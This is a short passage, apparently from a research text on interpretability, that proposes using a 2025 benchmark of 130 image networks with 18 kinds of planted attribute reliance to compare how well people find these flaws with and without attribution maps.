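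A study of unknown artifacts needs many different ones, because participants who have found one tag will look for tags in the next network. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides a suitable benchmark, although it was designed to test a program that searches for such flaws. The benchmark contains 130 networks with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as reliance on an object's colour or background, each with adjustable strength. Researchers could give these networks to people with and without attribution maps and compare how many flaws each group finds.
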